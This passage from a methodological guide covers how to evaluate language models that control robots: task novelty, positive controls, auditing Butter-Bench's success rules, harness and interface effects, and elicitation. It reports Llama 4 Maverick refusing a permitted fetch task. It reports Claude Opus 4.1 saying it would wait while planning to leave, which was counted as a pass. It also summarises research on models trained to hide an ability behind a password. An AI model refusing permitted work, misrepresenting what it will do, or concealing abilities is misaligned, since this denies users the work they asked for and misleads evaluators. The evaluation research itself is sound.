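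Tang and colleagues used tasks of this kind from LIBERO-PRO, in which the scene is from training but the instruction is for a different task. Their trained language model scored 74.4% on the original benchmark and 57.4% on these tasks. They took π0.5's scores from earlier studies, where it fell from 96.9% to 0.75%. π0.5 scored over 20 points higher than the language model on the familiar tasks, but it almost always fails on the new ones because it tends to carry out the task it learned for that scene. The language model's 17-point drop suggests that part of its high LIBERO score also depended on having practised those tasks.

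The new instructions could still be harder than the old ones. One way to check is to test a system that trained on neither. Chu and colleagues did this on RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark, using 16 multi-step tasks of types found in the benchmark's training data and 16 of types held out from it, with ten trials per task. RLDX-1, a policy trained on robot data, passed 21.3% of trials on the familiar types and 5.0% on the new ones. Claude Opus 5, which had not trained on the benchmark as far as Chu and colleagues knew, passed 26.3% and 28.1%. If the new tasks were harder in general, Claude's score would probably have fallen too. The check is imperfect because a task can be harder for one system than for another, and because Claude's full training data are unknown.

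Berman and colleagues paired language models with MolmoAct, a VLA that proposed each movement of a simulated arm. The language model could accept the proposal, edit it or replace it. On the 40 standard LIBERO tasks, with 200 trials per model, every language model did worse than MolmoAct did alone. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 accepted its proposals most often. The researchers used new tasks to test whether these models had recognised good advice or would have accepted almost any proposal.

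Berman and colleagues therefore made three new tasks from existing LIBERO scenes. MolmoAct alone solved none of them. Each language model had 12 trials per task, 36 in all. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 accepted far fewer of MolmoAct's proposals than before, which suggests they were responding to the quality of the advice. The older Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted proposals about as often as before, even though the advice was now bad. But rejecting bad advice was easier than doing the tasks. Only Mythos Preview solved a substantial share of them, though Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 did somewhat better than MolmoAct alone.

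These tasks were new to MolmoAct, which had no successful behaviour to draw on. For the language models, they may have been as familiar as the 40 standard tasks, or less familiar because LIBERO has been in public use for years. The experiment is good evidence about how language models handle an unreliable controller, but weaker evidence about how they respond to tasks that are new to them. When a report calls a task "novel", it is worth checking which part of the system the task is new to.

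### Redrawing hidden parameters

Even an invented task stops being new once a model has practised it or its solution has become public. Redrawing hidden parameters keeps the task new for longer. Before testing, the experimenter chooses a quantity that affects the correct action, such as a cup's weight or which package contains the butter, and sets a range of possible values. Software draws a value for each trial, records it and hides it from the model. A memorised motion will then work for some values and fail for others. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the physical properties in simulated science experiments.

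The range has to be wide enough that different values require different actions. If the same grip works for every cup weight, redrawing the weight adds no protection. A short list of possible values, such as Butter-Bench's three packages, may also let a model succeed too often by chance.

Redrawing also prevents a model from learning one answer during the test. In another of Berman and colleagues' tasks, models looked at a map of an L-shaped hallway and wrote all of the robot's commands in advance. Practice runs on the same hallway helped every model, and Mythos Preview did well after just one. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed a single trial, even after 20 practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models were learning a particular sequence and were not yet general planners. That may well be true, but the longer course was also harder, which could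 also explain the failures. Testing the models on a new hallway of the same length as the practice one would distinguish between the two explanations.

Redrawing the layout can't make a task unfamiliar to a model that has practised that type of task. A model trained on thousands of hallways would still have an advantage in a hallway whose layout it had never seen. This is a problem for the test if the claim is that the model can plan routes without having trained to do so, but not if the claim is only that it can plan routes.

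### How far one result extends

Researchers usually want to use a result on one unfamiliar task to learn something about others. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) provides a vocabulary for describing how tasks differ. It starts from a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", and classifies each change by what it affects. A different sink colour is a visual change because only the picture changes. Asking for "the orange object" instead of the carrot is a semantic change because only the wording changes. Using a heavier carrot that looks the same is a behavioural change because the robot must move differently. Some changes belong to several categories. Moving the carrot, for example, changes both the picture and the required motion.

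The taxonomy divides these categories into 22 narrower types of change. They cover goals, observations, robot bodies and hidden physics, but none covers a change of control interface or a world that moves while the model reasons. Those omissions matter little for a VLA whose interface stays fixed, but a team testing general language models should add both types.

Gao and colleagues then tried four base tasks and 55 changed versions on a real robot. They ran three VLAs five times in each condition, for 885 trials in total. They calculated whether policies that did relatively well on one type of change also did relatively well on another. On average, the correlation was 0.84 between different types of visual change, −0.07 between different types of semantic change, and 0.02 between types from different categories. Correlations across so few policies are very rough, but these do not support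 the idea that coping with a new background predicts coping with a new instruction or a heavier object.

Results for single changes may also fail to predict the effect of several together. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT under pairs of changes, and it did worse than the results for each change alone would suggest if their effects were independent. A genuinely off-distribution task often combines a new goal, a new body and a new interface, so a model could show only mild drops when each is tested separately and still fail completely when they are combined.

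Large collections of tasks reduce the problem but don't remove it. The three strongest agents tested by Wang and colleagues solved 34%, 25% and 24% of a core set of 456 tasks, but together they solved 48%, because they succeeded on partly different tasks. Choosing a single task could therefore have made any of the three look best. GPT-6 Astra's 34% also isn't an estimate of how often it would solve robot tasks in general, because Wang and colleagues left out tasks they judged easy and most of those that a related model, GPT-6 Luna, had already solved.

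To generalise statistically, an experimenter has to define the set of tasks the result should cover and then sample from it. People designed TwinFlipper and the three new arm tasks for particular purposes rather than sampling them from such a set. More trials on these tasks would only make the results for those same tasks more precise. Applying the results to other tasks requires an argument that those tasks make the same demands, and the weak correlations between types of change are a reason to be cautious about such arguments.

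A small population of instructions can be easy to define. For example, a scene with six movable objects and five places to put them gives 30 possible instructions. The experimenter could cross out any that are physically impossible or known to be in a training set, then draw from the rest at random. With time for 20 trials, the experimenter could run 20 different instructions once each, which would estimate success across that list far better than running one instruction 20 times. The result would still apply only to those objects, that robot and that interface.

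## Checking that the task can be done and is scored fairly

A task that is new to the model may also be impossible. The gripper may not fit the object, the label may not be visible to the camera, or the time limit may be too short. Failing such a task is not evidence about the model's ability. Laboratory scientists guard against this problem with a positive control, a sample that should give a positive result if the method works. In a robot test, the positive control is a person or program that completes the task through the same interface as the model, with the same information and in the same time. Without one, the experimenter can't tell whether the model or the test caused a failure.

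It is easy to overlook whether the robot gets enough information to do the task. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang and colleagues ran 391 tasks in two settings. In the Privileged setting, the agent could read the simulator's full state and restart as often as it liked before submitting an answer, usually a recorded robot motion. In the Standard setting, it had only the robot's sensors and usually no restarts. GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of the tasks in the Privileged setting and 30% in the Standard one. A Privileged success proves that some sequence of motions satisfies the success rule, but not that the robot's cameras provide enough information to find that sequence.

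The reference solutions in *EmbodiedLab* meet a stricter standard. Gao and colleagues built 35 simulated science experiments, 30 of which ask for a measurement or a similar result, such as the focal length of a lens. For each of these 30, a reference solution gets within the required tolerance using only the models' interface and instrument readings. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 41.4% of the 35 tasks, and its failures are unlikely to be due to impossible tasks. Gao and colleagues also tested guessing and found that the best fixed answer, given without any experiment, would be right in only 4% of instances on average.

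Different positive controls prove different things:

| What succeeds | What this proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A program that can read the simulator's hidden state | Some sequence of motions passes | Whether the sensors provide enough information |
| A scripted solution that uses the model's interface | The information and controls are enough for someone who knows the method | Whether a newcomer could work out the method in time |
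| A person who is new to the task and uses the model's interface | A newcomer can work out the method in time | How often people succeed, and which of their skills they relied on |
| A person working with an AI model | The two can do it together | Whether either could do it alone |

A scripted solution is the easiest of these to repeat. Running it at the start and end of each day would also reveal changes in the room or the robot, like the one that apparently ruined the shirt-folding trials. A human-AI team, which Drone-Bench uses as a baseline, is useful when a task requires programming that most people can't do unaided.

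### Butter-Bench's human operators

Three human operators served as Butter-Bench's positive control. *LLM robots can't pass butter*, Andon Labs' post about the test, says they steered the robot "in the same exact way an LLM would". The operators passed every trial on five of the six tasks, including Absence, which every model failed every time. The robot and its tools were therefore good enough for those five tasks. This is fairly strong evidence because Sharrock and colleagues designed the interface for language models, which put people at a disadvantage. On every task, the models' successful trials were faster than the people's.

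The human scores are weaker evidence of how models compare with people. Sharrock and colleagues cleared each model's context between tasks, but the human operators probably knew something about the building from earlier tasks. The paper also doesn't report how many attempts each person made.

The paper reports inconsistent human scores for the Wait task, in which the robot must stay until the recipient confirms taking the butter. The results table lists 67%, which would be two out of three if each person tried once. The limitations section lists 50% for "confirmation-dependent tasks", and the conclusion lists 100% for social tasks. Three people with one attempt each can't produce a score of 50%. Including the end-to-end task, which also depends on confirmation, doesn't explain the 50% either, because people passed that task every time, which would have raised their average.

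If the true figure is 67% or 50%, something about the task made capable people fail. Sharrock and colleagues accept that their way of communicating was difficult even for human operators. The instruction was probably part of the problem, since it covered delivering the butter and returning to charge but didn't mention confirmation. The models' standing instructions also said that Andon Labs was very busy and that they should ask questions only if necessary. Grok 4 announced its delivery and docked six seconds later. That was poor service, because nobody could have taken the butter so quickly, but it was close to the literal instruction.

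The models passed 10% of their Wait trials on average, so they still did much worse than the people. An experimenter could test how much of the models' failure came from the wording by adding "wait until I tell you I've taken it" to the instruction. If people then passed every time and the models still left early, that would be much stronger evidence of a weakness in the models.

### Butter-Bench's success rules

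An appendix to the paper lists what counted as success on each task. Most of the rules leave something unclear or allow a result that doesn't match the purpose of the task:

| Task | What counted as success | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Reaching the exit and adjusting position near the boxes | No distance defines "near" |
| Infer | Saying that the brown paper bag most likely holds the butter | Giving no answer counts the same as choosing the wrong package |
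| Absence | Noticing that the person is away, then asking or looking elsewhere | The main text describes asking as a requirement |
| Wait | Using the wait tool until pickup, or saying that the robot will wait for confirmation | A promise to wait is enough |
| Plan | Reaching the kitchen | Drifting there by accident counts |
| E2E | Asking for pickup in the kitchen, going to the desk after confirmation, asking for pickup again, and docking | The instruction is only "Pass the butter" |

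One of Claude Opus 4.1's trials shows how a model can pass under the Wait rule by promising to wait. The model told the recipient that it would leave once they had taken the butter, and it called the wait tool. In its accompanying reasoning, it wrote that it should "wait a brief moment and then head to the dock". The published extract contains no confirmation from the recipient. The trial passed, but the model may not have been waiting for the recipient to confirm.

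On the Infer task, the same model photographed the three packages, correctly suspected the paper bag, and turned the robot for a better view. It then turned too far, lost sight of the packages and went back to base without answering. Sharrock and colleagues counted this as a failure, although they note that gathering more information when uncertain is generally desirable. The model scored zero out of five on this task, but that is not good evidence that it couldn't tell which package held the butter, since at least one failure came from steering. Recording "right", "wrong" and "no answer" separately would have kept this failure apart from wrong answers. The distinction would matter in an office, where a robot that confidently brings the wrong package may be worse than one that asks for help.

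The Plan rule was wrong in the other direction, because it counted Claude's lucky drift around a corner as a pass. Sharrock and colleagues were probably right to discount that 60% score. But researchers should check failures for bad luck as closely as they check surprisingly good results for good luck, because otherwise their corrections will only lower scores.

The end-to-end instruction, "Pass the butter", is a reference to the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, and Gemini 2.5 Pro once replied with a joke from the show instead of doing the task. Gemini ER 1.5 failed three of its five end-to-end trials because it asked too many questions. But some of those questions were reasonable, since the instruction left out most of the steps that the success rule required.

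### How to audit a success rule

Automatic scoring doesn't remove these problems. *Veritas* (2026) audited the scoring programs of Agents' Last Exam, a set of tasks that AI agents do on computers, and found that the programs for 27 of 82 tasks accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one. One program passed a solution in which random numbers had replaced patients' survival times. The auditors tested 70 suspected faults by running a counterexample for each. They confirmed 36 and refuted 2, and one test failed to run. The other 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution, which served as the positive control, didn't get full marks in the auditors' set-up.

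*EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of engineering software tasks, describes a good way to test a scoring rule before using it. The rule has to accept the reference solution and other valid solutions, and reject deliberately flawed ones. The researchers label each example before the scoring program runs, and a second person reviews the labels without seeing the program's output. After some repairs, all 96 sampled reference solutions passed, as did 85 alternative solutions. The program also rejected all 21 empty submissions, but near misses would have been a harder test.

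A robotics team can do the same by staging a few trials. For the Wait task, an operator could make one ordinary delivery, one delivery by an unusual but acceptable route, and one in which the robot says it will wait and then leaves. If the scoring rule passes the third trial, the team should rewrite the rule before testing any model.

Two people who didn't design the task should also score every real trial separately, after someone has removed the models' names from the videos and logs and shuffled them. The scorers may still recognize a model by its speed or writing style, so they should use the video and the robot's path to decide whether the trial passed, except where the rule concerns what the model said. They can then read the traces (the records of the model's reasoning and actions) to find out why it passed or failed. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of delegated computer tasks, judges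 a task by why models succeed or fail as well as how often, because every model may fail a sound task. Its second reviewers could see the first rater's assessment, which can help catch errors but doesn't measure how well two people agree independently.

Two scorers can agree on many trials by chance. Suppose each passes 16 of 20 trials. If they had picked those trials at random, they would agree on 68% of the 20 trials on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the chance agreement from the observed agreement and dividing the result by one minus the chance agreement. If the scorers agree on 80% of trials, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A kappa this low suggests that the scoring rule needs rewriting. After rewriting it, the team should rescore every model's trials, not only the disputed ones.

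If the scoring rule has a numerical threshold, researchers can vary it. When Gao and colleagues made the tolerance ten times looser, the mean success rate on their 30 measurement tasks rose only from 19.3% to 20.7%, so strict tolerances were not the main reason for the failures.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A well-known dispute in 2025 was about puzzles rather than robots, but it raised the same questions about impossible tasks and unfair scoring. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers used four puzzles that they could make gradually larger, and gave each model 25 attempts at each size.

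One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks this takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Accuracy on every puzzle fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

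Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the models' failures to the test. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues included such puzzles and counted them as failures. Lawsen also argued that long Tower of Hanoi solutions might not fit within the models' output limits. At about ten tokens (word fragments) per move, a 64,000-token answer can hold the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk solution but not the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the 15-disk solution, they nearly always got it right, but the trials were too few for reliable statistics.

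The output limit couldn't explain all the failures, because most models failed before nine disks. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models were cutting their answers short before reaching the limit. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They defended the rest of their findings by pointing to where the errors occurred. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, long before the model reached the limit. Models also mostly failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

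Later experiments supported each side on a different puzzle. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable River Crossing puzzles, with ten trials per size. The model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty. But on the Tower of Hanoi, the model still struggled with about eight or more disks even when it had to produce only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer was not the only cause of its failures.

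In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let two models make one move at a time with a tool that blocked illegal moves and showed them the new position. The models failed at smaller sizes than before, often by going in loops, even though the tool should have helped if they were only losing track of the disks. The researchers ran each condition only once per model, so the exact sizes at which the models failed are uncertain.

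The Tower of Hanoi failures are harder to interpret. A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time, independently, would finish five disks 73% of the time and eight disks only 8% of the time. Its accuracy would seem to collapse even though it was equally reliable at every move. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that independent errors fit the data poorly. They proposed that small errors accumulate inside the network until they cross a threshold, and they offer this as an alternative to a "collapse of reasoning". Their formula matched the accuracy of three models on most of eight repetitive tasks, though it failed completely in one case.

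A different harness can change the result completely. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divided the Tower of Hanoi into single moves, had models vote on each one, and completed more than a million moves without a mistake. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) still reports a sharp collapse on long puzzles, in a test that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found something similar on long logic-circuit problems, where frontier models got about 1% right without tools. When a model could write and run code, it got 44 of 50 right. Shojaee and colleagues had deliberately excluded tools to test reasoning and not just whether the model could reach the answer. That choice is legitimate, but it means their results are weak evidence of what a model with a code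 interpreter can do.

The unsolvable crossings were an artefact that a positive control would have caught. With six pairs, there are only 8,192 ways to place 12 people and a boat on two banks, so a simple program can search them all almost instantly. At eight disks, the models really did fail to carry out a long sequence without help. That doesn't show they couldn't work out how to solve the puzzle, since the models Lawsen tested could write a program that solved it.

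### A fair comparison with people

Showing that a person can do the task is enough for a positive control. To measure how models compare with people, the experimenter also has to give both a fair chance:

1. **Instructions.** Give people and models the same facts, the same success conditions and the same chance to ask questions. Butter-Bench did the last of these on its end-to-end task by answering up to ten questions per trial from either. Try the wording on a few people first, and rewrite it if they misunderstand.
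2. **Interface.** Keep the information and the available movements the same, but present them in a form that suits each. A person may need buttons and a map to click on where a model needs text commands. Live video would give the person an unfair advantage if the model gets only still pictures.
3. **Practice.** Let both practise with the controls in a different room, and let the model keep its record of that practice. Since people remember the building from one task to the next, either use new people for each task or let the model keep its memory too.
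4. **Number of people.** Recruit at least ten and report how you chose them. If three people try once each and all succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate still goes down to 29%. With ten out of ten, it goes down to 69%. Having the same three people repeat the task wouldn't show how much people differ. The test for a difference between people and models has to allow for this.
5. **Scoring.** Mix the people's trials in with the models' and have the same blinded scorers apply the same rule and time limit to both.

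## Choosing the control interface and the effort allowed

A reference solution shows that somebody can do the task through the model's interface, but not that the interface suits the model. The same model can score very differently when the software around it (the harness) changes. In *Embo-Harness*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 20 simulated manipulation tasks with settings typical of a VLA, and it passed 43.3% of 60 trials. They then changed one part of the harness at a time and kept the changes that helped, after which the model passed 96.7% of trials on the same tasks.

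| Change to the harness | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spread each move over 8 control steps instead of 15 | 43.3% | 58.3% |
| Raise reasoning effort from medium to the highest setting | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| Add a separate planning step | 65.0% | 61.7% |
| Add 12 written reminders based on earlier failures | 65.0% | 60.0% |
| Remove the wrist camera | 65.0% | 30.0% |
| Send sharper images | 65.0% | 83.3% |
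| Let the model send several moves at once | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| Let the model hand control to a VLA when it chooses | 90.0% | 58.3% |
| Have a VLA propose each move and the model refine it | 90.0% | 96.7% |

The reminders lowered the score by three trials out of 60, which could easily be chance. The effects of the wrist camera and the sharper images are much too large to be chance. So the 43.3% score is for GPT-6 Astra in one particular harness, and the 96.7% score is for the same model with a better harness and a VLA.

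### From motor torques to a trained helper

Berman and colleagues compared control interfaces more widely, using 12 models and several robot bodies. The models chose each low-level action themselves (direct control), wrote or trained a controller, or steered a ready-made one.

The choice of interface changed how the models compared. On a simulated four-legged robot, Berman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote balancing programs about as good as those of the best Claude models, but did far worse than those models when setting the motors directly. When the models had up to four hours to train a controller, GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview produced the best ones.

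No model got the simulated humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position, whether it set the motors, wrote a program or trained a controller. But with a ready-made walking controller, models could steer the four-legged robot through simple navigation tasks by setting its forward, sideways and turning speeds. The best score across 11 such tasks was 54 out of 100.

Adding a trained helper can also expose a model's poor judgement about when to rely on it. When the VLA MolmoAct proposed arm movements, every model did much better than under direct control. But Mythos Preview, the best model under direct control, did worse with MolmoAct than Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode too many good proposals. GPT-6 Astra made the opposite mistake in the tests by Wu and colleagues. When it could hand control to a VLA, it did so for most actions, even where the VLA was unreliable, and its success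 rate fell to 58.3%.

Ready-made functions raise a similar problem, since they may do the hard part of the task. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write robot programs for seven tasks, with 100 trials per task at each level of control. Success fell steadily as the researchers replaced convenient human-written functions with basic ones, such as those for finding an object's outline or calculating joint angles. They therefore recommend judging models mainly on the basic functions.

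But convenient functions can also limit what a model can do. On one of the seven tasks, fitting a nut over a peg, three earlier systems that relied on a fixed set of functions passed between 0% and 9% of trials. Chu and colleagues instead gave Claude Opus 5 terminal access to the robot's own software, and it passed every trial. The terminal let it read the force sensors, which the other systems' functions did not expose. Opus 5 is also newer than the models in those systems, so the interface may not explain the whole difference.

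The right level of control depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a model understands how bodies move, it should control the motors or write the controller. If the claim is that it can plan a delivery, a good navigation system should do the driving. An assessment of misuse should include any trained controller that a malicious user could obtain, because, as Berman and colleagues point out, testing the model alone will understate what it can do with such a controller. Running the same task at two levels is often worth the extra work, because a model that fails when controlling the motors but succeeds with a walking controller probably has trouble with movement rather than with the goal.

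### Which visual aids helped

Berman and colleagues also tested giving the model extra information. For the arm, the most helpful addition was a cursor, a small red X on the gripper camera's picture. The model could move the X and look up what object was under it and how far away it was. On ten tasks with five trials each, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Every other model also improved considerably.

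For the four-legged robot, the most useful aid was a compass, a line of text giving the robot's heading in degrees. It improved the score of every model and reasoning setting that Berman and colleagues tested. They conclude that the models mostly needed better orientation, not another view of the scene.

Most of the other aids had little effect. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects made almost no difference on the arm tasks. On the navigation tasks, a crosshair in the middle of the picture also made little difference, and a depth heatmap slightly lowered the stronger models' scores. Replacing the forward camera with a view from behind the robot lowered Opus 4.6's score by 3.6 points but raised Mythos Preview's by 10.7. The view from behind tended to help when the model had to keep track of its own position and to hurt when the task depended on the forward view.

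An aid can also mislead. On a real four-legged robot, Opus 4.6 noticed from the crosshair that it was walking down a hallway at an angle, and corrected its course. In another run, it saw a small rubbish bin to the left of the crosshair and decided the way was clear. The bin was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it a couple of metres.

An interface that helps one model may not help the next. Fu and colleagues found that their models succeeded less often when camera images were added after each program than with text feedback alone, while a written description of what had changed in the scene helped. In Berman and colleagues' tests, older Claude models also did better with written descriptions than with images, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse with the descriptions. By November 2026, Wu and colleagues were getting large gains from sharper images and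 a second camera. The set-ups differ, but a team that designed its harness around a 2025 model would be wise to test those choices again on a newer one.

Whether an aid is fair also depends on the claim being tested. The cursor measures distance for the model. This is reasonable in a test of planning an arm's movements, where judging distance is a separate demand, but it would invalidate a test of whether the model can judge distance from a picture.

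### Pausing the world while the model thinks

A legged robot needs about 83 commands a second, and models without extended reasoning send 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. In real time, the robot would fall over before the model sent its second command, so Berman and colleagues paused the simulator.

A test that pauses the simulator while the model reasons shows whether the model can choose the right commands, and a real-time test shows whether the whole system can do the task at its present speed. Failure in a paused test is especially informative because slowness can't be the cause, but success is weak evidence that the system would work on a real robot, unless the task can wait. Berman and colleagues didn't pause the simulator for their arm tasks, since an arm bolted to a table can hold still while the model reasons.

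A model can score much higher when it has more time to choose each action. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built 100 small computer games for *Gym-Anything-RT* that require quick reactions, such as typing a code on a keyboard that keeps rotating. A reference program solved every game, so all of them were possible. GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 57% when they ran 64 times slower, and 75% when they paused for each action. Slowness therefore caused most, but not all, of its failures at normal speed.

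Pausing can also reverse a ranking. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that chooses from a list of actions in about half a second. GPT-6.1 Sol did better in five of six types of video game when the games paused. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. A buyer choosing a robot controller from the paused results could easily choose the wrong one.

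A model can compensate for some of its slowness by writing a program that reacts for it. When Aggarwal and Welleck let GPT-6 Astra run code, its success rate at normal speed rose from 9% to 31%. In the keyboard game, its script found and clicked the moving keys within 200 milliseconds. Allowing code is another interface choice, and a robotics team should normally allow it if the deployed robot could run such programs.

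A simulator that can't run in real time can still account for the model's delay. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, Zheng et al. (2025) measure how long each decision takes, multiply that by the simulator's frame rate and round up. They then advance the simulation by that many frames while the robot stands still. At 30 frames a second, a decision that takes 2.5 seconds advances the simulation by 75 frames. A team can also recalculate the delays for a model that is twice as fast, but it would have to rerun the trials because the robot would meet different situations.

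A robot may stand still while the model thinks, or it may keep moving. In Pan and colleagues' games, the last command stays active, so a character that was running keeps running. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that researchers rarely specify what the robot does while it waits. It recommends that they report whether the simulator pauses, how long each decision takes, and how old the observation is when the action takes effect.

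### Telling the model about its body

A language model may have no information about the robot it controls beyond its instructions and camera images, whereas a human operator can usually look at the robot first. During the development of Butter-Bench, a model drove the robot down some stairs. Sharrock and colleagues then told the model that it was a wheeled robot, and it began avoiding stairs. Since one sentence changed its behaviour, the model probably failed at first because it lacked that information.

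The sentence telling models about their wheels didn't prevent every fall. Models often failed to tell stairs from ramps and other surfaces. Sometimes a model that was trying to warn people about stairs moved closer to photograph them and drove off the edge because of poor control, which another reminder about its wheels would not have fixed.

Llama 4 Maverick declined to fetch butter because it had no arms, even though it had been told that it could carry things people put on its tray. The instructions mentioned the missing arms before the tray, which may have contributed to the refusal. An experimenter could check this by changing the wording to "people will place items on your tray, so you don't need arms" and running the task again. If the refusals stopped, the original wording was probably part of the cause.

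Sharrock and colleagues argue that nobody can list every physical constraint of a complicated robot. That is true of deployment, but a test can still tell the model what a new operator would learn from a minute's inspection, such as the robot's size, how it moves, what it can carry and what its controls do. The instructions should leave out anything the test is meant to measure. One of Berman and colleagues' navigation tasks checks whether a model knows which gaps its robot can fit through, so telling the model which gaps are wide enough would defeat the task's purpose.

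The model also has to end the task correctly. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, flew close enough to its target in 90% of attempts but succeeded in only 35%, because it had to declare its arrival and did so too early or not at all. The 90% figure is better for judging navigation, and the 35% figure for judging whether the drone could operate unsupervised.

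### Prompts, reasoning and further training

Even with a good interface, experimenters may need to put more effort into drawing out a model's abilities, which is called elicitation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies elicitation as part of its work on dangerous capabilities. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* mentions research in which elicitation improved models about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Its checklist for researchers includes starting from a suitable baseline, running a pilot, fixing glaring failures and keeping the test data out of development. Researchers also share techniques that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

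For a robot, the baseline could be the simplest harness that gives the model the information and controls it needs. The pilot would be a few trials, with somebody reading the full record of each. If the model keeps sending angles in degrees when the robot expects radians, the team should fix the instructions before spending a week on trials.

More reasoning is the easiest extra effort to add, but it doesn't always help. Berman and colleagues found little effect in most of their tests. Across three reasoning settings, Opus 4.6's navigation score varied by only 2.6 points, while Mythos Preview's varied by nearly 14 across its own settings. GPT-6 Astra passed 58.3% of Wu and colleagues' trials at medium effort, 51.7% at high and 65.0% at the highest setting. Each setting had 60 trials, so the dip at high effort may well be chance.

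Extra reasoning is more likely to help when a task doesn't require quick reactions. Aggarwal and Welleck found that raising GPT-6 Astra's effort from low to the highest setting improved its score from 58% to 66% on such versions of their games, but only from 8% to 9% on the real-time versions. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that extra computation sometimes got a faulty program to run but not to complete the task. Models that reviewed their own answers sometimes changed correct ones to incorrect ones.

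A low limit on the number of responses can make a model look less capable than it is. On a set of long robot-arm tasks, Chu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 50% of trials within 100 responses and 70% within 200. Its success rate then levelled off, ending at 72.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 kept improving until about 400 responses but reached only 24%. A curve of success rate against number of responses is much better evidence than the success rate at a single limit, because it shows whether the model was still improving when the experimenters stopped it.

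Further training can reveal abilities that prompting does not. *The Elicitation Game* tested this with language models that researchers had trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, further training recovered the ability best. Putting examples in the prompt worked moderately well, as did writing the start of the model's answer. Directly altering the network's internal activity was ineffective. Because the abilities were hidden artificially, the ranking of methods may not carry over to robots, but the results suggest that failed prompts alone are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

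Training can also teach a new skill, which makes the result harder to interpret. Qwen3.8-27B improved greatly on LIBERO after Tang and colleagues trained it on that benchmark. This is good evidence that the model could learn the tasks, but it doesn't show that the model already had the ability. A team that uses training should report how many examples or practice trials it used, because a model that needs only ten examples probably already had most of the skill.

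### Practice, retries and luck

Practice falls between prompting and training, because the model sees the results of earlier attempts but its weights stay the same. In Berman and colleagues' hallway task, models wrote every command in advance. Practice helped all of them on the easy course, but neither Opus 4.7 nor Mythos Preview completed the long course, even after 20 practice runs.

Without the 20 practice runs, lack of practice could plausibly have explained the failure on the long course, because it had hurt the same models on the easy course. The result still applies only to this way of practising. A model that could watch a camera and correct itself during a run might complete the long course.

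Giving a model a longer record of its attempt doesn't always improve its performance. In their robot arm tests, Berman and colleagues deleted most of the record of each attempt, keeping only the first 10 turns and the latest 6 or 12. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse, and some models did better with the shorter record.

Retries require a choice of what to count. Success within *k* attempts means that at least one of the *k* attempts succeeds. Success in all *k* means that every one does. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probabilities are:

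- success within *k* attempts: 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*
- success in all *k* attempts: *p*^*k*

A robot that succeeds on 30% of attempts has about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.7³) and a 2.7% chance of succeeding all three times (0.3³). A researcher could honestly report either figure as the robot's success rate. The first is relevant if failures do little harm and someone can recognise a success, and the second is relevant if the robot has to carry three full glasses without dropping any.

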